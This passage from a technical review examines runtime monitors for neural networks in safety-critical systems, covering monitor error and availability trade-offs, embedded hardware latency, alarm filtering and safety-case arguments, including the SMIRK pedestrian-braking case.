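The position check should be judged more leniently, because it reduces availability only on images taken outside the cone, where the system is not meant to operate. Losing those outputs may not matter. Inside the cone, the detector was wrong on 19.6% of the images. The property check and the box monitor together rejected 25.5% of these images, caught 32.7% of the errors and lowered the error rate on the remaining images to 17.7%.

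These results fall far short of what a landing system needs. If the target were an error rate of 1% among accepted images, a monitor that rejected correct outputs as rarely as the box monitor does would have to catch about 96% of the errors, and the box monitor caught 20%. The detector was a very small model that failed on a fifth of the images, so a better detector would help at least as much as a better monitor.

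Dario and colleagues similarly conclude that availability remains too low for deployment in safety-critical systems, even with individual monitors. They call the loss of availability a major open challenge for all three types. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their approach, so these results are not the best each type could achieve.

### Fog, blur and noise

The researchers altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, to imitate bad weather and faulty cameras. These changes don't affect the position check, because the aircraft's recorded position stays the same, so the researchers compared only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results, with the shares of images rejected and errors caught calculated as before.

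| Images | Error rate, no monitor | Properties: rejected | Properties: errors caught | Boxes: rejected | Boxes: errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 20.3% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 76.2% | 14.3% | 21.8% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 100% | 100% | 30.2% | 33.7% |
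| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 13.2% | 5.8% |

With mild Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each pixel, the property check leaves no residual hazard, but this is no safer than switching the detector off. The check removes the hazard by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the detector was right on about two thirds of them.

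Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for noise, which may mean the camera is failing. Rejecting foggy images also fits the design, since the ODD in this experiment includes only clear daylight. But a system meant to land in fog could not use this monitor, because it rejected most of the medium-fog images even though the detector was right on 74% of them.

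In effect, the property check detects conditions such as fog or blur rather than individual errors. Within those conditions, the share of errors it catches is about the same as the share of all images it rejects, or slightly lower. It can also miss a condition. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, but the check rejected hardly more images than it did without blur.

The box monitor has the opposite weakness. In strong noise it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs, which is worse than rejecting outputs at random. A likely reason is that noise often makes the detector miss the runway entirely, so the box monitor has no detection to check.

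These results are a good reason to combine the two, because the property check can remove clearly abnormal images and the box monitor can then look for errors among the rest. Dario and colleagues also argue that the monitors complement each other because their separate safety gains on unaltered images sum to 0.127, close to the combined gain of 0.097. This is weaker evidence, since three unrelated monitors that rejected the same shares of images at random would have gains summing to 0.101 and a combined gain of 0.086, a smaller difference.

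### From rejected images to avoided accidents

Catching an error in one image does not necessarily prevent an accident. The general form of the three measures, which Guerin and colleagues give first, therefore covers everything that happens after an output. R_S is the total safety score of those later events and R_M the total progress of the mission:

SG = average of (R_S with the monitor − R_S without it)

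RH = average of (R_S with a perfect DNN − R_S with the monitor)

AC = average of (R_M without the monitor − R_M with it)

The researchers applied both versions to a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the simulated car stops if the detector registers someone in its path or if the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor checks image contrast and whether detections are consistent from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, rain or missing pixels.

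The monitor looked good when measured frame by frame. It caught about three quarters of the errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. About 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those accidents. This is roughly four out of eight, too few for a precise estimate. The availability cost rose to 0.80 when measured by accidents.

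The car loses so much driving time because it stops at the first alarm and stays stopped for the rest of the 220-frame run. If a monitor raised false alarms at random on 6.5% of frames, the car would stop after about 15 frames on average. A car that could resume driving would lose much less time.

In another test, a drone that no longer knows its position searches camera images for a safe place to land. A monitor examines each candidate area at higher resolution and rejects those that seem to include a road or a building. The monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard measured across candidate areas, but about a third of the hazard measured at the landing place finally chosen. In some cases it made the landing less safe. Rejecting a good area can leave the drone with no good alternative, so false alarms here reduce safety as well as availability.

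### Inputs chosen by an attacker

All these rates assume that nobody chooses inputs to deceive the monitor. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can try to deceive it and the DNN at the same time. *TERMon* notes that researchers have repeatedly bypassed proposed detectors once they knew the decision rule. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as defending the DNN against them.

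A monitor's high detection rate on standard attacks can fall sharply under an attack designed to evade the monitor, as Rossolini and colleagues found in their experiment. The lower rate they measured applies only to the attack they tried, and a more effective attack could reduce it further.

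## Running the monitor on embedded hardware and acting on its result

In an embedded system, the monitor usually shares memory and a processor with the DNN, and it must finish before the controller acts on the DNN's output. If the monitor rejects the output, the system needs a fallback.

### Memory and computation

Suppose a DNN with ten classes computes 512 features, and developers have 50,000 reference images. At four bytes per value, the feature vectors take 50,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 102 MB. Comparing a new image with all of them takes 50,000 × 512, or about 26 million, multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The other methods need far less:

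| Method | What the monitor stores | Memory | Work per output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 50,000 feature vectors | 102 MB | 26 million multiply-adds |
| On/off patterns | 50,000 patterns of 512 bits | 3.2 MB | 800,000 comparisons of 32 bits each |
| Mahalanobis distance | A 512 by 512 covariance matrix and ten class means | About 1 MB | 270,000 multiply-adds |
| Error predictor | Weights of a network with 64 hidden units | 0.13 MB | 33,000 multiply-adds |
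| Activation box | A lower and an upper limit per neuron | 4 KB per box | 1,024 comparisons |

Even the exhaustive search takes little computation compared with the DNN itself. ResNet-18, a small image classifier with 512 features, takes about 1.8 billion multiply-adds per image, and the search adds only about 1.4%. Memory is the bigger problem, since the stored features take up more than twice as much space as ResNet-18's 47 MB or so of weights. At 30 images per second, the monitor also has to read about 3 GB of stored features every second, competing with the DNN for memory access. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also identifies memory as a limitation of nearest-neighbour methods.

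A monitor that runs a separate neural network needs much more computation. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) report that their detectors took about as long to run as the DNNs they monitored.

### Shrinking the reference data

Storing two bytes per value instead of four halves the 102 MB. Product quantisation saves more by splitting each vector into short pieces and replacing each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a table. With 64 pieces and 256 table entries for each, an image takes 64 bytes instead of 2,048, so all 50,000 images take 3.2 MB, plus about 0.5 MB for the tables. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) found that finer quantisation improved the uncertainty estimates in language tasks but slowed inference.

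Developers can also store fewer examples. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) reports similar OOD detection with a random 1% of the ImageNet training images. That sample still contains about 12,800 images, whereas 1% of a 50,000-image training set is only 500. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (2024) replaced stored text examples with cluster representatives. This saved at least 95% of the memory and made inference 11 times as fast on one dataset.

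Approximate search saves time by examining only the stored vectors that are likely to be close. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) found that such a search took less time than computing the features.

All these shortcuts can change the confidence level. An approximate search may miss the nearest vector and return one further away. Suppose the true distance is 3.1, which corresponds to a confidence level of 0.87, but the search returns 3.6, which corresponds to 0.80. A system that requires 0.85 will then reject the output unnecessarily. Storing fewer examples also makes distances larger. Product quantisation can make them larger or smaller, so it can also raise the confidence level of a wrong output. Developers therefore need to calibrate with the same compression and search method that the deployed monitor uses. This makes the confidence levels right on average, but it does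 not recover the lost detail.

### Refitting the monitor to the quantised network

Developers often quantise the DNN, storing its weights, and sometimes its activations, in eight bits or fewer instead of 32. This makes the DNN smaller and often faster, but changes its activations. Suppose a box monitor fitted before quantisation has an upper limit of 3.18 for one neuron, and the quantised DNN represents activations in steps of 0.05. An activation of 3.18 becomes 3.20, so the monitor rejects the image that set the limit.

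Such changes may not show up in test accuracy. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, rounded the weights of several DNNs to four bits. The predicted class changed for only 3% to 6% of inputs, but the most similar item in a collection changed for 33% to 46% of queries. If rounding changes each score by at most ε, no other result can overtake the top one when it leads by at least 2ε. Training a classifier pushes the correct class's score well above the others, but it does not separate the nearest stored item from the second nearest.

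These figures probably overstate the effect on a distance monitor. Swapping two neighbours at almost the same distance hardly changes the score, and eight-bit rounding is much finer than four-bit rounding.

Quantisation can make familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to tell apart. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that the gap between the two groups' average confidence scores grew from 1.29 to 1.53 after successful eight-bit quantisation, but that poor quantisation made the scores overlap more. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) found that uncertainty estimates from Bayesian networks, which treat weights as uncertain, became substantially worse at three bits.

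A threshold chosen before quantisation can be wrong afterwards, so developers need to run the reference data through the quantised DNN, recompute the class means, covariance or boxes, and then repeat the calibration and testing.

### Measurements on embedded boards

*Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) treats speed and detection quality as joint requirements. Developers first set a required AUROC and response time, then search for image sizes and formats that preserve the AUROC. They quantise the best candidates and time them on the target board.

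The team applied this method to two detectors for small robot cars. For a detector of unusual rain and brightness, it cut response time by 37.5% and kept 96.5% of the original AUROC. For a detector of unusual motion, it cut response time by 51.2% and kept 99.3%.

Several results would have been hard to predict without measuring. On the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, using 16-bit numbers was usually slower than using 32-bit numbers. A version of the first detector using 26-by-26-pixel images had an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but only 0.5 for rain. One accelerator chip did not support the DNN's original activation function, so the team had to change the design. They also regenerated the calibration set for the eight-bit version.

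Newer measurements cover a wide range of hardware:

- Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, trained a smaller network to imitate an OOD detector. They timed both on the Jetson Nano's ordinary processor, because another network may occupy its graphics processor.
- *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a monitor for train doors.
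- *Vmem-φ* (2026) monitors spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, on microcontrollers.
- *TERMon* checks eight numbers against recorded ranges on a programmable chip.

| Monitor | Hardware | Time per check | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues, original | Jetson Nano | 132 ms on average | 12.4 MB |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues, compressed | Jetson Nano | 54 ms on average | 4.4 MB |
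| Railway doors | Jetson AGX Xavier | 5.0 ms on average, 8.9 ms at most | Under 34 MB |
| *Vmem-φ* | 80 MHz microcontroller with floating-point hardware | 10.8 ms at most | 57 KB |
| *Vmem-φ* | 72 MHz microcontroller without it | 247 ms at most | 57 KB |
| *TERMon* | Programmable chip | Two clock cycles | 720 bytes |

In Rahiminasab and colleagues' work, compression lowered AUROC from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for unusual backgrounds.

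Some of these times also exclude much of the computation. *TERMon*'s two clock cycles exclude computing the eight numbers, and the *Vmem-φ* times exclude running the spiking network and collecting its raw values. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) computes the features on another machine and times only the scoring on the microcontroller. Engineers need the total time from the camera image to the decision.

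### Why the slowest result matters

A controller that runs ten times a second needs each result within 100 ms, and a low average latency does not ensure that. Swami (2026), in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, running the same image classifier either on the GPU with 16-bit numbers or on the CPU with 32-bit numbers. The predictions differed on fewer than 1% of images. Swami then gave the board other work, including heavy processor load, disk access and four Bluetooth connections.

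| | GPU | CPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time, no other work | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms |
| Average time, combined load | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms |
| 99th percentile, combined load | 10.9 ms | 165.1 ms |

The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of the runs finish. Under the combined load, about a quarter of the CPU runs missed the 100 ms deadline. Both versions would have passed an accuracy test, and a speed test on an idle board would have shown only a small difference between them.

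Swami attributes the result mainly to the GPU's reserved access to memory. The two versions also used different software and number formats, so the test does not isolate the cause. At ten outputs a second, 360 outputs an hour are slower than the 99th percentile, so that figure is not a worst case. A hard deadline requires an upper limit on the combined time of the DNN and monitor under the heaviest load the system may face.

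A robot can crash if its monitor's result arrives too late. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) drove a small robot towards an obstacle 40 times, relying on an out-of-distribution detector to stop it. The detector flagged at least one image in every run, but in five runs the result came too late and the robot hit the obstacle. The median check took 0.54 seconds, while the last two checks before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. The robot ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will get processor time.

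A missing result should therefore count as a rejection. A watchdog timer can enforce this by triggering the fallback if no result arrives by the deadline. It also helps to choose a method that does the same work for every input, such as a box check or an exhaustive search, because the time for an approximate search can vary between inputs.

### What the system does after a rejection

The simplest response to a rejected output is to hold the last accepted value. Whether this is safe depends on how far the machine moves in the meantime. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A DNN uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple controller steers. The monitor allows implausible headings for less than two seconds, and another rule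 can limit them to three occurrences in 20 seconds.

At the aircraft's speed limit of 5 metres per second, a heading error of 10 degrees moves it sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or 0.87 metres per second. Holding the steering straight for two seconds would add 1.7 metres to its distance from the centre line. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a similar taxiing system in which the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line. An aircraft already 2 metres from the line would stay within that limit, but one already 4 metres away would not.

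For longer interruptions, the system needs another source of information or another controller. Zoppi, Khokhar et al. suggest in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that a car could consult GPS data or alert the driver when its classification of a road sign is uncertain. He et al. use a switch that disconnects the DNN and activates a fallback, such as dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. Dead reckoning becomes less accurate over time, so it is only suitable for temporary use. Their other options are to stop the aircraft or contact a remote operator.

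The fallback must not fail for the same reason as the DNN, so a second DNN that uses the same dirty camera offers little protection. But dirt does not always require a fallback. In a study by He and colleagues, a dark spot on the lens mattered mainly near the horizon and near the front wheel. Their monitor therefore takes the spot's position into account, which avoids false alarms from harmless dirt.

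Stopping is not always possible. Zoppi and colleagues note that a railway system can stop a component after repeated missing outputs, whereas aerospace systems have to keep working. An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not when it is about to land.

Handing control to a person takes time, so the warning has to come early. Sharifi and colleagues forecast the aircraft's distance from the centre line far enough ahead to allow time to react, and use the pessimistic end of the forecast. Their monitor responds to danger rather than to every DNN error, and it doesn't need access to the DNN's activations. They judged the speed and computing needs of their most accurate version acceptable.

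A factory robot usually has an easier fallback. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project with Hitachi in which a simulated robot arm moves a workpiece while a person reaches into the same space. A learned planner, surrounded by protective checks, generates the arm's movements. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each check improved safety, and combining them improved it further. The checks also intervened in some scenarios the planner would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but publishes no rates, so outsiders cannot judge the trade-off.

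False alarms also matter less when a person is already checking the result. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) tested a monitor for a DNN that helps a human operator inspect welds at a car factory. The monitor detected 90% to 100% of images with substantial blur or abnormal brightness, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false.

### Filtering alarms over time

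At ten outputs a second, a monitor that falsely rejects 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. No driver would tolerate a car that braked that often. A filter can reduce the number by requiring several rejections close together. If the monitor rejects each output independently with probability p, the chance that it rejects at least two of three is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

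For p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. The table lists the average number of false alarms per hour, counting every output at which the rule is met. It also lists the chance of an alarm at any one output during a lasting fault, for monitors that reject 60% or 20% of outputs in that period.

| Rule | False alarms per hour | Alarm chance, 60% rejected | Alarm chance, 20% rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
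| Any rejection | 360 | 60% | 20% |
| Two of the last three | 11 | 65% | 10% |
| Four of the last six | 0.005 | 54% | 2% |

Filtering works well with a monitor that detects most faulty outputs, but it can remove most of the benefit of a weak monitor. The box monitor in the runway experiment caught only about 20% of errors.

The calculation also assumes that consecutive results are independent, but a shadow that causes one false rejection will probably still be there in the next frame. Suppose the 360 false rejections an hour come in one-second runs of ten. Each run would trigger both filters, so the four-of-six rule would produce 36 false alarms an hour instead of about one every eight days. *TERMon* makes the same assumption in its estimates and notes that developers must test the rule on normal outputs in their original order.

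The DNN's errors also come in runs. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single error rarely causes an accident, because engineers design safety-critical systems to survive any single failure. Persistent errors are more dangerous because another part of the system may fail while they last.

Filtering delays the response to those errors. *TERMon* tested its monitor on a DNN whose stored weights had been deliberately corrupted. In the harmful case that was hardest to detect, the monitor flagged 66.5% of the outputs. The two-of-three rule would detect this corruption within twelve outputs at least 99% of the time, and the four-of-six rule would do so 93.6% of the time. Twelve outputs take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 metres.

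The system can discard each rejected output immediately and hold the last accepted value, using the filter only to decide when to slow down, stop or hand over. It also needs a rule for returning to the DNN. A stricter threshold for returning than for leaving prevents rapid switching.

Another approach includes changes over time in the score itself. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) compares the current features, label and softmax values with those from a few recent steps. The monitor stores 16 to 20 steps, which would take about 33 to 42 KB for 512 features and ten classes. This comparison can miss a steady error because the error looks consistent from one frame to the next.

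*TCUQ* also adapts its rejection threshold to recent scores and uses a controller to limit the long-run share of rejected outputs. This keeps the system available but could be dangerous in lasting fog. As the threshold adjusts to the foggy images, the monitor may start accepting outputs that it would have rejected when the fog first appeared.

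## Using confidence levels in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Developers write it before the system enters service and update it afterwards. A confidence level can support one claim in the safety case, that the system rarely acts on a DNN error.

### A small safety case

Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians on country roads in daylight. The hazard is that it hits a pedestrian because the DNN reported an empty road. The main claim is that, within the ODD, the car acts on such an error less often than a stated number of times per hour. Four smaller claims support it:

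| Part | Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD | The car uses the DNN only on country roads in daylight | A written ODD, checks on position and light, and test results for each condition |
| DNN | At most one output in 1,000 is wrong | Results on test data that nobody used for training or tuning |
| Monitor | It accepts at most 10% of the DNN's errors | Results on errors made by this version of the DNN, with the monitor running on the car's hardware |
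| Fallback | After a rejection, the car slows down in time and without causing another accident | Braking tests and measurements of the slowest response |

A safety argument uses confidence levels to support its claim about the monitor, which decides whether to accept each output of the network. If the monitor accepts outputs with a level of 0.99 or more, the developers have to show how rarely a wrong output gets a level that high. Good calibration is not enough to show this. If 99% of the outputs are correct, a monitor that gives every output a level of 0.99 is well calibrated but accepts every error.

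If the confidence levels are calibrated, developers can forecast the expected number of errors among accepted outputs by adding up one minus each output's confidence level. For 36,000 accepted outputs with an average level of 0.9999, the forecast is 3.6 errors. Developers can compare this forecast with the number of errors they find in tests.

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, express the claim about the DNN as a contract. It can be written as

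P(G(i, M(i)) given A(i)) > required performance

where i is an input and M(i) is the DNN's output. A stands for the assumptions, such as daylight, and G for the guarantee, such as finding a pedestrian who is partly hidden. The contract promises nothing about inputs that break the assumptions, so the safety case needs separate evidence that such inputs are rare or that the system detects them.

They also mark six points where an assessor should ask for more support. Two concern the whole system, namely whether the assumptions hold and whether the required performance is high enough. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the conclusions that developers draw from the test results. Test data often share the biases of the training data and may lack rare situations.

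Burton and colleagues looked for groups of activations in a pedestrian detector that responded to the lower half of the body, then masked that half in the test images. The ten groups they list were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians before masking and 5% to 25% afterwards. Developers could not tell from a count of missed pedestrians that the DNN relied on legs. Using internal activations to find weak points in the test data before deployment is different from using them to accept or reject outputs on the road.

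An average over all test images can hide a lack of images from dangerous conditions in the ODD. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes directing a limited number of tests at high-risk conditions and stating which of these conditions have too few tests. A safety case can then limit its claims to the conditions with enough evidence.

### From errors per output to failures per hour

The rate of undetected errors is

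outputs per hour × P(error) × P(accepted given an error)

At ten outputs a second, the car produces 36,000 outputs an hour. With the values in the safety case, it makes 36,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 3.6 undetected errors an hour.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous operation, SIL 2 corresponds to a dangerous failure rate of at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ per hour. The rate in the example is 3.6 million times the upper limit.

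That comparison is too harsh, because the standard counts only dangerous failures and most errors are harmless. The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how developers might close the gap.

| Step | Assumption | Rate per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count undetected errors | As above | 3.6 |
| Count each run of errors once | A run lasts 30 outputs, or three seconds | 0.12 |
| Keep only the dangerous runs | One run in 1,000 hides a pedestrian in the car's path | 0.00012 |
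| Add a radar | The radar misses one in 100 of these pedestrians | 0.0000012 |

The result, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, is still just above the SIL 2 band. Each factor needs its own evidence and applies only to the cases left over from the row above. The radar's figure, for example, must apply to pedestrians the camera has missed. If heavy rain affects both sensors and the radar misses one in ten of these pedestrians, the rate is 12 times the SIL 2 limit.

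Combining frames can make the result look far better than it is. If undetected errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.0001⁵, or 10⁻²⁰. Assessors should not accept that figure, because errors tend to occur in consecutive frames.

### Errors that the DNN and the monitor share

The last factor in the formula must also be conditional on an error. Suppose developers estimate it by inserting wrong outputs on randomly chosen images and counting how many the monitor accepts. Haze makes both the DNN and the monitor less reliable:

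| Condition | Share of images | DNN's error probability | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 99% | 0.0001 | 2% |
| Hazy | 1% | 0.09 | 50% |

The DNN's overall error probability is about 0.001, and the monitor accepts 2.5% of the inserted errors. Both measurements are accurate, but multiplying them gives an estimate of 0.9 undetected errors an hour, which is 18 times lower than the true rate of 16. The estimate is too low because nine out of ten real errors occur in haze, where the monitor accepts half of them.

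A monitor that shares the DNN's training data or reads its activations has more ways to fail on the same inputs. In the runway experiment described earlier, the box monitor accepted about 80% of the detector's errors. At that rate, the car in the example would have 29 undetected errors an hour.

The conditional probability also changes whenever developers retrain the DNN. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved the car's learned controller at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. The monitor was conventional software with its own laser scanner, and it braked if a collision seemed likely. They recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

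| Traffic and controller | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, second stage | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal, fifth stage | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles, second stage | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles, fifth stage | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth-stage controller crashed 26% less often than the second-stage one when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each had the monitor. Training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent but left more that it could not. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the fifth-stage car with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Developers who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

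The simulated car was far worse than any real one, and the five controllers came from a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. However, the effect occurred even though the monitor was about as independent as a monitor can be, with its own sensor and no learned parts.

Better training can also help a monitor. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, reports that three OOD detection methods separated familiar from unfamiliar images better as the classifiers became more accurate, until the classifiers began to overfit. Those tests did not measure how many errors the methods caught. Henriksson also says that developers must retune any method with adjustable settings for each new version of the DNN. It is safest to remeasure the DNN and the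 monitor together after every change to either.

### How many error-free tests a claim needs

Suppose accepted outputs are wrong with probability p. The chance that n independent tests contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, developers need this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

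In the example, about one accepted output in 10,000 is wrong. To support that rate, the developers need 30,000 accepted test outputs without an error. If the monitor rejects 20% of outputs, they need 37,500 test images. If one accepted output is wrong, the requirement rises to about 47,000 accepted outputs, and with two errors it rises to about 63,000.

The tests must be independent and reflect the mix of conditions in operation. That rules out using 30,000 consecutive video frames, which cover 50 minutes of driving. Collecting 30,000 images at one every ten seconds would take 83 hours, and even those may not be independent on a long foggy drive. Developers must also fix the threshold before the test and run new tests for each new version of the DNN.

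Testing the DNN and the monitor separately takes almost as many images as testing them together. To show that the monitor accepts fewer than 10% of errors, the developers need a sample of 29 errors, and the monitor must reject them all. A DNN that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs makes 29 errors in about 29,000 images. The developers could get errors faster by adding artificial fog or noise to the images, but the monitor may reject those errors more readily than the ones that occur on the road.

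The same rule also limits confidence levels. To support a level of 0.9999 with 95% confidence, a calibration bin needs about 30,000 outputs without an error. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the rule requires three million hours of driving without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years. Road tests alone cannot support such a claim, so the safety case has to combine several sources of evidence.

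### A published case: braking for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator. It follows AMLAS, a University of York process for building safety cases for machine learning, which calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence. The ODD is very narrow, covering only country roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

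When the radar reports an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then reconstructs the part of the image around the detection and rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is too large. This monitor is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as cones. The driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has no chance to counteract sudden braking.

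In this design, a rejection means that the car does not brake. A false alarm from the monitor can therefore leave a real pedestrian unprotected. An independent team measured both effects on 208,884 simulated images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
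| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the monitor brought them within the limit but raised the share of nearby pedestrians missed from about one in 560 to one in 32. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement.

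Two details weaken that conclusion. The last requirement originally required 99% of sequences to have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, not 3%. The detector alone meets the 1% limit, but the system with the monitor does not.

The extra misses also mostly involved one human figure. The development data contained three figures, and this test used three others: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 misses the monitor added, 2,546 (92%) were images of the construction worker, probably because his clothes were unlike those in the development data. The published counts imply that the complete system missed him in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole, and road workers are among the pedestrians such a car is most likely to meet.

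The number of images also overstates the evidence, because they came from roughly 1,900 scripted scenes and many are neighbouring frames. In the final tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian was too close for the car to stop. The team repeated all 25 with slightly different values, and SMIRK braked every time. By the zero-failure rule, 50 such tests support a failure rate below about 6%, and only if the scenarios are a random sample. These were not, because the team chose them to cover combinations of speed, distance and direction.

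SMIRK is still valuable because anyone can check its safety argument, whereas safety cases for commercial products are rarely public. Even so, SMIRK's industrial partners were reluctant to be named on anything that might suggest liability, so the published record mostly does not show who contributed what.

### Requirements on risk and availability

A safety case should state how many outputs the system must accept as well as how many errors it may let through. Otherwise, a monitor could meet the error limit by rejecting nearly everything. Henriksson derives both requirements from a hazard analysis and then looks for a threshold that satisfies them.

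The main example is a DNN that labels every pixel in a street scene. Its risk is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions, and its coverage is the share of pixels that the monitor accepts. Suppose the risk must be at most 0.05 and the coverage at least 50%. Tightening the monitor's threshold until the risk fell to 0.05 left 62% coverage, which met both requirements. No threshold brought the risk down to 0.02. In that case, Henriksson suggests training the DNN further, revising the requirement or reducing the ODD.

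This example used training images, so the results could be worse on new ones. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied the method to other driving datasets, using the Mahalanobis distance for each pixel. Their example requirements were a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. They call a dataset in-distribution if some threshold meets both requirements, so the term depends on how well the DNN performs rather than on how unusual the images are.

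A limit on the share of pixels the monitor rejects can miss failures on small but critical objects. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels takes up about 0.05% of the area. The monitor could reject every pixel of that pedestrian with almost no effect on coverage. A safety case therefore needs separate requirements for pedestrians and other critical objects.

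### Whether a learned monitor only moves the problem

Some researchers regard monitors as an essential part of the safety case. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in their University of York review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that the evidence in a safety case applies only within the ODD, so the system has to detect when it is outside the ODD. They call OOD detection a vital component for autonomous systems.

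The review also finds uses for the detector throughout development. Developers can set a measurable requirement for it, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. They can also use it to find gaps in the training data, and make its results a condition for releasing the software. Once the system is in service, a rising rejection rate can show that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds. If the detector rejected 2% of images in testing but rejects 10% on the road, the developers need to find out why, even if no accident has occurred.

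The opposing argument is that a learned monitor, such as an autoencoder or error predictor, only moves the problem, because it has its own training data, blind spots and errors and so needs a safety case too. Farhad and colleagues make a similar objection to autoencoders, and Terrosi and colleagues call it illusory to assess a monitor once and then rely on it while the controller changes.

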